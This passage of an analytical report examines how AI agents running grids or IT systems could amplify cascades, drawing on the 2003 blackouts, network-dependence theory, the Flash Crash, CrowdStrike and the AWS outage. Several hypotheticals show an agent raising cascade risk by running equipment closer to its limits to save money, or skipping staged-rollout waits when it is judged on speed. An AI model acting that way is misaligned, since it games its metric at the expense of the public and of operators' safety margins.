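When an agent has operational control, the operators' limited time to respond starts running once its actions begin to cause trouble, and the agent may keep acting while they work out what is happening. If it acts once a minute, the crew whose remedy takes effect after 26 minutes could have 26 more actions to understand by then. This is a strong reason to let operators suspend an agent's access before they finish diagnosing the problem.

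### The collapse after 16:05:57

Sammis–Star disconnected although it had no short circuit. Its relay was of a common type that divides the voltage on a line by the current to get the apparent impedance:

*Z* = *V* / *I*

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so *Z* drops. A severe overload does the same. With voltage at 90.8% and current at 120% of the rating, *Z* is 0.908/1.20, or about 76% of its value at nominal voltage and rated current. The zone 3 setting on this line also covered faults well beyond the line's far end, as a backup for other relays, so it responded to a wide range of low *Z* values, including the one produced by the overload.

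Over the next five minutes, relays with similar settings disconnected 13 more important lines. Power that had lost its direct routes into northern Ohio and Michigan took longer ones, and at 16:10:38 a surge began to flow around Lake Erie through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. Seven seconds later, automatic relays had separated the Northeast from the rest of the eastern grid without any action by control room staff.

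| Phase | Duration | What could still act |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, from the first major line loss to the loss of Sammis–Star | 60 min 16 s | People, if they noticed by about 15:40 |
| From Sammis–Star to the first line losses in Michigan | 4 min 39 s | Automatic load shedding, if someone had installed it |
| From Michigan to the separation of the Northeast | 9 s | Relays and automatic load shedding |
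| Spain 2025, from the Granada trip to the loss of synchronism | 22 s | Equipment that absorbs reactive power automatically |

The crew in the example needs 10 minutes just to carry out a decision, so even with better training or a quicker diagnosis it would be too slow for every row except the first.

The Task Force is not entirely consistent about the second row. It says that after 16:05:57 neither operators nor automatic intervention could have limited the cascade with the tools available. Elsewhere it says that automatic load shedding for low voltage, had it existed in northeast Ohio, might have acted by 16:09 and reduced or eliminated the later overloads. The two statements are compatible if the first refers only to the equipment installed that day.

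The time people have to intervene also depends partly on design choices, such as relay settings. The investigators estimate that without the fast zone 3 trips, each overloaded line might have stayed in service for as long as 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something. One smaller line near Canton did carry 160 to 180% of its normal rating for about 20 minutes. Without those trips, the slow phase might have lasted another 15 minutes to an hour, long enough for manual load shedding. Keeping the lines in service longer would have increased the risk to them and to whatever was beneath them.

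Automatic load shedding acted in the final seconds, with mixed results. It dropped 10,648 MW in New York and 7,800 MW in Ontario once the frequency had fallen far enough. Most of New England kept its power, partly because its generation nearly matched its demand. New York City lost power even though its utility had automatically dropped more than 40% of its load. Nobody had coordinated the relay settings at many power stations with the load shedding, so those stations disconnected too early and generation kept falling while the scheme cut demand to match it.

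### People who supervise automation

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that keeping a person in charge while machines do the routine work, an obvious response to the slow phase, can expand the problems of human operators rather than remove them. Her central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may become. Operators are left to monitor the system and step in when it fails. Because they rarely control it by hand, they have little practice when they have to take over, which happens in the hardest conditions.

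FirstEnergy's control room fits this description well. The operators had learned on the job, had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training for emergencies. Their certificates mainly covered normal operation. When the alarms stopped, they should have checked many separate displays themselves to work out the state of the grid, which was normally unnecessary because of the alarm program.

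Bainbridge's paper is an argument about industrial control, so it gives no failure rate for people who supervise AI agents. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to look for ironies that persisted. Case studies can show that the problem outlasted the equipment of the 1980s, but they can't give a value for *t*(detect) in a particular control room.

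A utility could measure that number itself by freezing the alarms or the agent's summaries during a simulator exercise, without telling the crew, and timing each of the four parts of the response. If an agent does the routine switching, the utility would also have to repeat the exercise regularly, since the crew's skills may decline from lack of use.

### A five-second pause in the futures market

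Financial exchanges have a brake that works at machine speed. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and recovered within minutes. Part of the crash took place in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A fund manager was using a program to sell a large number of these contracts. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

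The rule treats high volume as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. If 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders pass contracts among themselves and the volume doubles, the program sells 18,000, even though no lasting buyer has appeared. Something like this happened in the E-Mini. High-frequency traders absorbed the selling for about nine minutes and then began to sell as well, which increased the volume and made the program sell faster. As in Spain, a local rule that seemed sensible contributed to a feedback loop, and again no AI agent was involved.

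At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buying interest increased and prices began to recover. The fund manager's program, which had been driving the fall, kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, so the pause had worked without anyone finding or stopping the program.

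CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but slides from the American securities regulator, SEC (2010), also show the rebound starting at the pause. One successful use does not show that five seconds is always enough. In FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an official advisory committee say that the pause worked well but might be too short if major news were moving the market. Five seconds is also too short for people to diagnose much, so the pause probably helped because buyers and their programs could respond to a price that had stopped moving.

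A market can stop like this because nobody has to trade during those five seconds. Orders wait, owners keep their contracts, and the exchange restarts from almost the same state. Traders may lose money or miss an opportunity, but the halt itself does not damage what they are trading.

Customers on a grid keep drawing power whether or not anyone is sending commands. Generation has to match that demand continuously, and any difference immediately changes the frequency. In the last seconds of the 2003 blackout, the frequency around Detroit began falling at 2 hertz per second. At that rate it takes 1.25 seconds to drop from the normal 60 hertz to 57.5, where relays start to disconnect generators. A five-second freeze on all switching would have lasted four times as long and would have blocked load shedding.

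Operators can still pause an AI agent by holding back its commands while relays and other automatic controls keep running. This is safe if the grid is stable when the pause begins, as it was in Ohio at 15:05. If the agent has already switched off a line that the grid needs, or is halfway through a series of switching actions, the pause leaves the grid in that condition until someone corrects it.

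## The Italian blackout of 2003 and the mathematics of coupled networks

On 28 September 2003, six weeks after the North American blackout, Italy lost power from the Alps to Sicily. Johnson's *Analysing the Causes of the Italian and Swiss Blackout, 28th September 2003* puts the number of people affected in Italy and parts of Switzerland at more than 56 million. No AI agent was involved. Physicists later used the blackout as an example of a cascade between power and communications networks, and built a theory of how much coupling such a cascade needs. The theory is useful, but its best-known paper describes the blackout rather differently from the official investigation.

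### Twenty-four minutes in the Alps

At 3 a.m. that Sunday, Italy was importing about 6,950 MW, a quarter of the power it was using, because foreign electricity was cheaper. The official account comes from UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe. Its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that the system still met the N-1 rule at that moment, but the Swiss grid was close to the limit and met the rule only if measures that operators in Italy would have to take were counted.

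At 03:01:42 the Mettlen–Lavorgo line in Switzerland, loaded to about 86% of its capacity, sagged too close to a tree and disconnected. Staff tried to reconnect it about seven minutes later. A protective device blocked the attempt because the heavy flow towards Italy had pushed the voltages on either side of the break too far out of phase, and reconnecting the line could have damaged nearby generators.

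A second Swiss line, Sils–Soazza, was now carrying about 110% of its rating. It could do so for roughly 15 minutes, but the operators did not know this. The Swiss coordination centre had one operator on shift. Nine minutes after the first line failed, the centre phoned Rome and asked for a 300 MW cut in imports, which only brought Italy back to its agreed schedule. The cut took another ten minutes, so it was too small and came about four minutes too late.

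A better remedy would have been to switch off Italy's pumping stations, which were using about 3,500 MW to lift water into reservoirs for the next day. UCTE names this as the appropriate countermeasure, and operators customarily did it in emergencies, without a written agreement. Operators in the Rome control room could also have cut 1,200 MW of industrial load within a minute or two if somebody had told them how serious the situation was.

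Sils–Soazza also hit a tree, at 03:25:21. About 12 seconds later, automatic relays had cut Italy off from the rest of Europe, and the country was short of 6,646 MW. Automatic schemes then disconnected pumps and customers amounting to about 10,900 MW, which would have been more than enough to replace the imports. But the disturbance also disconnected Italian power stations that had been supplying about 7,500 MW, so the total loss reached about 14,200 MW. The remaining generators raised their output and demand fell slightly with the frequency, which together contributed 1,400 MW. That left a gap of

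14,200 − 10,900 − 1,400 = 1,900 MW

The frequency kept falling until it reached 47.5 hertz, when the remaining generators disconnected to avoid damage. The grid collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation.

Italy had survived a similar separation in May 1993, when it lost 4,100 MW of imports and automatic load shedding steadied the frequency at about 48.8 hertz. The smaller loss may have helped, but according to UCTE the main difference was the voltage collapse and loss of synchronism that accompanied the 2003 separation. UCTE also reports that engineers had built the links between countries for mutual assistance, and that growing trade had since led operators to run the system "closer and closer to its limits" under security criteria that had hardly changed.

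### What the communications network did

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, *Nature*, 2010) gives a different account, in which the shutdown of power stations made parts of the Internet fail, and this caused more power stations to break down. Power stations need communication nodes for control, and communication nodes need electricity, so a failure can spread from one network to the other and back.

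UCTE attributes the blackout mainly to the failed reconnection, the slow and inadequate response to the overload, the instability and voltage collapse, and the trees, none of which was a communications failure. Most of the power stations disconnected because their own protection detected an abnormal local condition, such as low frequency. The communications failures that UCTE describes came during the restoration. At 06:31, three hours after the collapse, the national control centre lost all data from the areas around Florence and north of Rome, and later from Naples and Palermo. Staff had to travel to substations to operate switches by hand.

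*Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008), which the *Nature* paper cites for its account, also describes the feedback as occurring during the restoration. The two networks therefore did depend on each other, but this made the recovery harder and did not spread the collapse. UCTE thought that the first loss of data had little effect on the restoration time, though it also blamed remote-control problems for slow progress in the south.

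The *Nature* paper's map of Italy, on which failures alternate between power stations and Internet servers, shows a run of the model. The run starts with the removal of a single power station, and the model connects each server to the nearest station. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a later review by some of the same researchers, calls the map a "cartoon of a typical cascade", which seems an accurate description.

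### Two networks that cannot work without each other

The mathematics does not depend on what happened in Italy. It is easiest to explain for a single network in which each node has an average of *k* links, placed at random. Nodes fail at random, and a share *p* survives. The model assumes that a surviving node works only if it belongs to the largest connected cluster, called the giant component.

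Let *S* be the share of all the original nodes that still work. A surviving node has on average *kS* links to working nodes, and the chance that it has none is *e*^(−*kS*). So

*S* = *p* (1 − *e*^(−*kS*))

When *S* is small, the right-hand side is close to *pkS*. If *pk* is below 1, the right-hand side is less than *S* for every positive *S*, so the only solution is *S* = 0. The network therefore breaks into small fragments when fewer than 1/*k* of its nodes survive, and *S* shrinks smoothly to zero as *p* falls toward 1/*k*.

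Buldyrev and colleagues take two such networks, A and B, and pair each node in A with one node in B. If either partner stops, so does the other. The cascade begins when a share 1 − *p* of A's nodes fail at random and their partners in B stop. Any nodes in A that have lost their connection to A's giant component then stop too, along with their partners. Because B's links differ from A's, these losses cut off other nodes from B's giant component. Those nodes stop, and so do their partners in A. The process repeats until no more nodes fail.

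For two networks with the same *k*, the equations for the end state reduce to a single line. If *μ* is the share of pairs that still work, then

*μ* = *p* (1 − *e*^(−*kμ*))²

The equation has a square because each pair now needs a link to a working node in both networks. For small *μ* the right-hand side is close to *pk*²*μ*², which is far smaller than *μ* itself. A small working cluster therefore cannot sustain itself, and either a large one survives or none does. When *p* has fallen to 2.4554/*k*, the large cluster still contains a fraction 1.2564/*k* of all pairs, but it disappears if *p* falls any further.

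With four links per node, the two equations give these results:

| Nodes that survive the initial failure | Still working, single network | Still working, two fully dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The single network keeps working until only 25% of its nodes survive the initial damage, but the coupled pair needs about 61.4% to survive. Near that threshold, one percentage point of extra damage cuts the working share of the pair from 37% to zero. These figures apply to very large networks. In simulations with 1,000 to 64,000 nodes, networks near the threshold sometimes kept a giant component and sometimes lost it after the same amount of initial damage.

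A small increase in the initial damage can trigger total collapse, but the collapse may take many stages. If 60% of the nodes survive the initial damage, just below the threshold, the share still working after each stage is 53%, 43%, 39%, 36%, 34%, 33%, 31%, 30%, 28%, 27%, 25%, 22%, 18%, 11% and 0%. The losses shrink from nine percentage points per stage to about one and a half, and then grow again. Havlin and colleagues show the same plateau in simulations with 128,000 nodes. An operator or an AI agent judging by the trend around the eighth stage would conclude that the cascade was dying out. The model does not represent time, so it cannot be used to estimate how many minutes the plateau would last.

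Coupling also changes which networks are robust. A few highly connected hubs help a single network withstand random failures. But when two networks depend on each other, an uneven distribution of links makes them more vulnerable than an even one with the same average, because a hub in one network may depend on a node in the other that has only one or two links. A major substation, for example, could fail because the minor communications node that serves it has failed.

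### When only some nodes depend on the other network

Full dependence is an extreme assumption. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) let only a share of the nodes in each network depend on the other. The collapse is still abrupt when that share is large, but becomes gradual when it is small.

Suppose that the initial failures occur in the grid, that every communications node needs mains power, and that only a share *q* of the power stations need a communications link to keep running. For two random networks with the same, sufficiently high average number of links per node, the collapse of the communications network changes from sudden to gradual when *q* falls to about 0.21. At that value, with an average of four links per node, the communications network disappears when about 46% of the grid's nodes survive the initial failures, instead of 61% with full dependence,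 and part of the grid keeps working without it.

This suggests that the owner of a power station should make sure it can run safely on local controls when it loses contact. Backup power for communications nodes makes them less dependent on the grid, but it runs out. Johnson reports that backup supplies for parts of the Internet failed or ran out of battery power during the Italian blackout. Two networks may therefore become more tightly coupled over the first few hours of an outage.

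The 21% figure also depends on links being placed at random, whereas real grids mostly connect nearby places. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) studies square lattices, the simplest network of that kind, and finds that any dependence between two of them, however weak, makes the collapse abrupt. A single lattice collapses when fewer than 59.3% of its nodes remain, and two fully dependent lattices collapse below 82.6%. These thresholds are higher than those of the random networks above, although both kinds of network have four links per node. Neither a lattice nor a random network closely represents a power grid, so the 21% figure doesn't establish a safe level of dependence for a real one.

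### How many failures each failure causes

Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, approach cascades without a map of the network. They treat a cascade as a family tree, in which each failure causes a random number of further failures. The average number is λ. One initial failure causes λ others on average, each of these causes λ more, and the expected total is

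1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

as long as λ is below 1. At λ = 0.5 the expected total is 2 failures, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. At λ = 1 the sum has no limit. Above 1, a single failure has a real chance of spreading until it runs out of equipment.

Individual failures vary widely around these averages. If the number of direct consequences follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for many small independent chances, a failure causes nothing further with probability *e*^(−λ), which is 61% at λ = 0.5 and 41% at λ = 0.9. Out of ten failures, about six would stop at once in the safer grid and about four in the more dangerous one. Neither an operator nor an agent that learns from the results of its own actions could reliably tell the two grids apart from so few cases.

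An agent that saves money by running equipment closer to its limits would raise λ, and a made-up example shows how quickly. A grid has lost a line, and nobody has yet restored its safety margins. Each further failure adds load equal to 10% of their rating to five other lines, and a line disconnects if this takes it above 100%. The loadings are spread evenly between 60% and 92%, so the lines at risk are those above 90%, which make up 2/32 of the total. That gives

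λ = 5 × 2/32 ≈ 0.31

and an expected total of about 1.5 failures. Now the agent brings in cheaper power from far away, and the loading of every line rises by 4 percentage points. The share of lines above 90% triples to 6/32, λ rises to about 0.94, and the expected total becomes 16. The lines carry about 5% more power, and the expected cascade is 11 times as large. The average loading has gone only from 76% to 80%, which would worry few people who looked at that number alone.

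The example keeps λ constant throughout the cascade. In Ohio, λ probably rose with each lost line, so a constant value would have understated the danger.

An agent that acts on many elements at once can enlarge a cascade in two ways. If one faulty command disconnects *m* pieces of equipment, λ stays the same but the expected total number of failures rises to *m*/(1 − λ), so 20 disconnections at λ = 0.9 lead to an expected 200 failures. The agent can also raise λ by responding to each failure with changes that burden many other lines. In the example, before the extra imports, a response that put the same 10% on five more lines would double λ to about 0.63.

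An agent could also lower λ by moving load away from the few lines above 90%, or by disconnecting some customers soon after the first failure.

### Testing the models on real grids

The Italian grid allows a simple check of the theory of dependent networks. According to Rosato and colleagues, its 380 kV network had 310 nodes and 361 lines. Each line has two ends, so the average node had 722/310, or about 2.33, links. In two fully dependent random networks with that average, 2.4554/2.33, or about 105%, of the nodes would have to survive the initial failure to prevent total collapse. Taken literally, this means the system would collapse even with every node intact.

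The Italian grid ran for years without collapsing. It was not a random network, its lower-voltage lines provided extra connections, and power stations could evidently run for some time without a communications link. An engineer would have to correct the model for these differences before using its thresholds.

A more basic problem is that the model counts a network as working as long as it stays connected. After the separation, most of Italy's grid was still connected, but it collapsed because it was 1,900 MW short of power. A small, isolated part of the grid in the south, supplied by one power station, kept running after the rest of the country had gone dark. In the model, a cluster that small would have stopped working.

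Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) examined this difficulty in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* They simulated random failures and deliberate attacks on 40 areas of the eastern American grid, using a model that calculates power flows to estimate the size of each blackout. They then compared these sizes with two measures based only on the pattern of connections. The measures showed some of the same trends as blackout size, but agreed with it only weakly in individual simulations. They concluded that judging a grid's vulnerability from its connections alone can be misleading. An agent that ranked lines by their position on a network map could therefore protect the wrong ones.

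Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) questioned whether more coupling means more risk. In *Reducing cascading failure risk by increasing infrastructure network interdependence*, they compared a model like that of Buldyrev and colleagues with more detailed models of a grid and its communications system. In the detailed models, communications let the grid respond intelligently during a cascade, and more coupling made the system less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case. This fits the events in Switzerland quite well. If the Swiss operators had had a reliable way to switch off the Italian pumps within the first 15 minutes, that extra link between the two control systems could have prevented the blackout.

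Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2012) found that a moderate amount of coupling between networks is best. Their paper, *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, uses a sandpile model, in which each node collects load until it topples and passes the load to its neighbours. A few links between two networks suppress the largest cascades, because each network can pass some of its load to the other. With too many links, large cascades also spread from one network to the other, and the added capacity lets the whole system hold more load, which makes the largest cascades even larger.

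Italy's links to its neighbours gave it access to reserves from the whole continent and let it run on cheap imports, but on 28 September they also exposed it to power line failures caused by two trees in Switzerland. The sandpile model can't be used to calculate how many megawatts of imports would have been best, because its load is an abstract quantity that does not obey the laws of power flow.

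These studies reach different conclusions partly because they model different kinds of coupling. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, a node stops working when it loses its partner. Brummitt and colleagues study links that share load, and the benefit that Korkali and colleagues found comes from links that carry information and commands. An agent with operational control would add information and command links, which can reduce risk. If equipment could not run without the agent, it would also add the kind of dependence that Buldyrev and colleagues describe.

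The result depends heavily on what happens at a substation when the agent stops sending commands. If local controls take over and keep the equipment within safe limits, the grid loses some efficiency. If the equipment stops, or needs a new command every few seconds to stay stable, every site the agent controls depends on the agent's data centre, which itself needs electricity. The owner can find out which is true by disconnecting the agent on a day when demand is low.

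Of the theory's predictions, abrupt collapse seems the most likely to hold for real systems, although the exact thresholds do not. Overvoltage relays with thin margins, like those in Spain, can produce the same pattern, which also appears in the branching calculation as λ approaches 1. In each case, the system's average condition gives little warning. An agent that moves a little closer to the limit each day, and checks whether anything bad has happened, could get good results until the day of the collapse.

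AI may also couple systems that have no physical connection. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Australian research agency CSIRO, points out that common models, shared software and synchronised automation can create paths for a cascade that do not appear in a purely physical model. Shared software already does this in cloud services. The survey deals mainly with attackers and does not measure the effect, but such a cascade could also happen without an attacker. Suppose two utilities on separate grids use agents built on the same language model, and an update makes both agents misjudge how much load a hot line can carry. Both grids would lose their safety margins on the same afternoon. Even if each utility had measured its own λ correctly the day before, neither would have counted the other's grid as part of its risk. If they had planned to share spare transformers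 and repair crews, both would need them at once.

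## Three IT failures that spread through automated systems: CrowdStrike, AWS and US air traffic control

In a power cascade, each failed line or power station puts more strain on its neighbours. Computer networks can fail in the same way, but software can also fail on millions of machines at almost the same moment because they all received the same file. This happened to customers of the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) began when two automatic programs interfered with each other, and it lasted more than half a day because the recovery work overloaded the system. In November 2026, work on one router in Arkansas disrupted air traffic control across most of the United States.

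Each of these failures began with an action that a company might well allow an AI agent to take, such as publishing an update or configuring a router. The companies and officials involved have not attributed any of the failures to an agent.

### CrowdStrike: one file on millions of machines

CrowdStrike's Falcon product runs a program called a sensor on customers' computers to look for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early to catch malicious software that loads before anyone logs in. Unlike most errors in ordinary programs, an error in the kernel can stop the whole computer.

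CrowdStrike updates its sensors in two ways. New versions of the sensor contain code and go through extensive tests for Microsoft's certification. Between versions, the company sends out small configuration files to respond quickly to new kinds of attack. These files specify which patterns the existing code should look for. Certification tests use the configuration files that exist at the time and don't cover later ones.

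CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a sensor version released in February 2024, which added a way to detect attacks through named pipes, a mechanism Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for about five months because every configuration file had a wildcard in field 21, which accepts any value, so the sensor never had to read that field. On 19 July, CrowdStrike published a file with a specific pattern for field 21. Sensors looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

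Several layers of testing missed the fault. The 12 automated test cases all had the wildcard in field 21, and a stress test used a pattern that matched any value. The program that checks each new file before release compared the file with the definition, which specified 21 inputs, but not with the code, which supplied 20. An AI agent deciding whether to publish the file would have seen that every test had passed and that several earlier releases had caused no trouble. Publishing would have been a sensible decision on that evidence.

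TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows devices. That small percentage understates the harm because the crashed devices included machines at hospitals and airlines. Computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they do not use this file.

### What a staged rollout would have changed

In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a small share of machines first, and to more only if those machines keep working properly. According to *Post-mortem · Deploy / operator error*, an unsigned engineering summary, CrowdStrike staged new versions of the full driver but sent configuration files to everyone at once.

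If the first group, or ring, had held 0.1% of the machines that eventually crashed, about 8,500 would have crashed. According to the same summary, the first crashes occurred at 04:09 UTC and the company released the corrected file at 05:27, 78 minutes later. A two-hour wait between rings would therefore have given the company time to find the problem and replace the file before a second ring received it.

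A rollout program has to treat a missing report as a failure, however. A computer that crashes while starting up sends no error report, so a program that counts only reported errors would classify a first ring of crashed computers as healthy. When FirstEnergy's alarms went quiet in 2003, its operators assumed that nothing was wrong.

Staging also delays new protection for customers outside the first ring. CrowdStrike sends these files because attackers change their methods quickly, so the delay leaves those customers exposed for longer. Measuring an agent by how fast it responds to new attacks gives the agent a reason to shorten the wait or skip a ring.

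### Fast withdrawal, slow repair

CrowdStrike could replace the faulty file in just over an hour because it distributed all its files from one place. But computers that had already crashed could not download the fix. Someone had to start each one in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows that does not load the sensor, then delete the faulty file and restart. Many had encrypted disks, and unlocking them also required a recovery key. If each repair took ten minutes, repairing 8.5 million computers would take about 1.4 million hours of work.

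Almost six days after the first crashes, more than 97% of Windows sensors were online compared with the week before, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The figure reached about 99% five days later, within the normal weekly variation. It covers all Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed, so the recovery rate among the crashed machines was probably lower. The crashes did not damage hardware, whereas failures in a power grid or factory sometimes do.

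CrowdStrike could thus disable a customer's computer remotely in seconds, but needed a person at the keyboard to bring it back. The ease of withdrawing a file is therefore the wrong measure for Haufe's test of whether anyone can undo a step before harm occurs.

CrowdStrike made several changes within weeks. The sensor now checks the length of the list before it reads from it, and a separate check compares the number of fields with the number of inputs when engineers build a new version. Tests must try a specific pattern in every field. New configuration files go to a small test group and then to successively wider rings, with a waiting period in each, and the company rolls them back if problems appear. Customers can also choose where and when they receive these files. A hospital can use this to keep some of its computers on the older file for a while, and it doesn't then depend entirely on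 CrowdStrike's judgement of what is healthy. (The company hired two outside firms to review its code; the description of the changes is its own.)

### AWS: how two programs deleted an address

AWS rents out computing power and storage from groups of data centres called regions, the largest of which is in Northern Virginia. On the night of 19 October 2025, a database service in that region called DynamoDB became unreachable, and the outage that followed lasted about 15 hours. Thousands of websites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, crashed or slowed down, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *how aws deals with a major outage*.

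The trouble began in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates names such as web addresses into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB runs on a large, changing set of machines, and AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for it. That is too many for people to keep current by hand, so AWS automated the work.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program. A Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines should receive the traffic for each address. Enactors put the plans into effect. Three Enactors run independently in separate parts of the region, so that the updates continue if one of them fails. On that night, one Enactor was unusually slow:

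1. The slow Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and began to work through the addresses.
2. While it struggled with delays, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A fast Enactor took one of the newest plans and quickly applied it to every address.
4. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat the check from step 1, which was by then long out of date.
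5. The fast Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted all plans much older than its own. These included the old plan that was now in force.

The deletion removed every numerical address from DynamoDB's main entry. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the damage and engineers had to correct the record by hand.

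Each rule here was reasonable by itself, like most of the rules in Spain. The slow Enactor relied on an outdated check, just as the two agents in the three-line corridor relied on outdated line data. Conventional programs like the Enactors normally act very soon after reading the state of a system. An agent built on a language model, such as the AI coding agents that Amazon's engineers also use, may spend seconds or minutes reasoning before it acts.

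A common software fix is to have the directory check each change at the moment it is written. The directory accepts the change only if the writer correctly identifies the plan it is replacing. Otherwise, the writer has to start again with fresh data. A second rule could block the deletion of any plan in use. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

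### Why the outage outlived its cause

Engineers identified the faulty DNS record after 50 minutes and restored it by 2:25 a.m. The outage continued for almost twelve more hours.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's main address record becomes empty |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
| 4:14 a.m. | They limit incoming work and begin restarting the server managers |
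| 5:28 a.m. | All physical servers have leases again; the network backlog starts |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects the health-check failures |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new virtual servers at normal speed |
| 1:50 p.m. | Customers can start new virtual servers normally |

The second failure was in EC2, the service that rents virtual servers to customers. Management programs keep track of the physical machines behind it. Each program holds a lease on its machines, a time-limited claim that it has to renew every few minutes using data stored in DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers that were already running carried on, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

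When DynamoDB came back, the managers tried to set up new leases for all these machines at once. There were so many machines that the attempts timed out before they could finish. Each failed attempt added another to the queue, and the managers entered what AWS calls "congestive collapse".

Engineers also use the broader term "metastable failure" for a system that stays down after the trigger is gone because the recovery work keeps it overloaded. Such a system can stay either healthy or collapsed with the same equipment and the same number of users.

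An invented example shows how this is possible. A manager looks after 800 machines and can do 100 units of work a minute. Each machine's lease must be renewed every ten minutes, which takes one unit, so the normal load is 80 units a minute. Replacing an expired lease takes two units. If the new lease isn't ready within ten minutes, the request fails and the machine rejoins the back of the queue, but the manager still does two units of work on the failed request when it reaches the front.

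Now an outage lets all the leases expire and leaves an hour's work in the queue. Every attempt finishes too late, so all 800 machines try again every ten minutes. That makes

800 × 2 / 10 = 160 units a minute

against a capacity of 100. The queue grows by 60 units each minute, and the manager works flat out without producing a single valid lease. Repairing the original fault doesn't help, because the original fault is no longer what keeps the system down.

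Engineers can fix this by reducing the load, which grid operators would recognise as a form of load shedding. If an engineer empties the queue and lets in only 10 machines a minute, new leases take 20 units and renewals at most 80. The manager never falls behind, and all the machines have leases after 80 minutes. The AWS engineers did much the same. They had no established procedure and tried several other measures first, but at 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting selected managers, which emptied the queues. Restoring the leases took another 74 minutes.

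An agent that responds to errors by retrying or ordering more servers makes a metastable failure worse. A thousand customers' agents also make it worse, even if each retries only once a minute. Each agent has reason to retry, because a single request takes almost no resources and might succeed.

The length of the first outage probably mattered too. The leases expired gradually over more than two and a half hours, so a quicker repair would have left fewer to replace, perhaps few enough for the managers to handle. The time to prevent the later collapse was during this outage, when the engineers were busy with what looked like the whole problem.

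### Health checks that removed working machines

Once EC2 could start new virtual servers, another program had to send each one its network settings. Because that program had its own backlog, many new servers were running but could not yet communicate.

This caused false failures in the health checks of AWS's load balancers, which distribute incoming requests among many machines. A health check tests each machine regularly and takes it out of service if it does not respond properly. AWS had started using new servers in the health-check system before their network settings arrived, so some checks failed even though the machines being tested were healthy. Because the next check might succeed, healthy machines kept leaving and rejoining the service. This switching put more load on the health-check system and slowed it down, which triggered an automatic response that withdrew capacity from whole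 zones of the region at once. Some customers' remaining machines could no longer handle their traffic.

The effect resembles that of the Spanish overvoltage relays, where a local test removed equipment that everyone else needed. But AWS engineers were able to disable the automatic withdrawal. They did so at 9:36, 2 hours and 44 minutes after their monitoring had detected the problem, and the available machines returned to service.

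Other services ran into trouble because they tried to replace machines that seemed faulty. AWS Lambda, which runs short programs for customers, lost servers after failed health checks when EC2 could hardly start new ones. The data service Redshift began to replace machines whose credentials had expired, got stuck halfway, and left some customers unable to use their data until 4:05 the following morning. Replacing a suspect machine is normally cautious, but only if a replacement is available, and neither service checked for that before taking the old machine out of use.

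The separation between regions contained most of the damage. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies. However, some Redshift customers in every region could not log in for about an hour and a half, because a defect made the service query a system in Northern Virginia. AWS's support centre switched successfully to another region but then locked out legitimate users, because an account system returned invalid data. Its designers had prepared it for that system failing to respond, but not for invalid responses.

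AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and to improve how it slows incoming work as a queue grows. It is also adding tests of the recovery process. Ordinary load tests might not have found this collapse, because the managers could handle normal operation at full scale and failed only when they had to start again from nothing.

### The router in Arkansas

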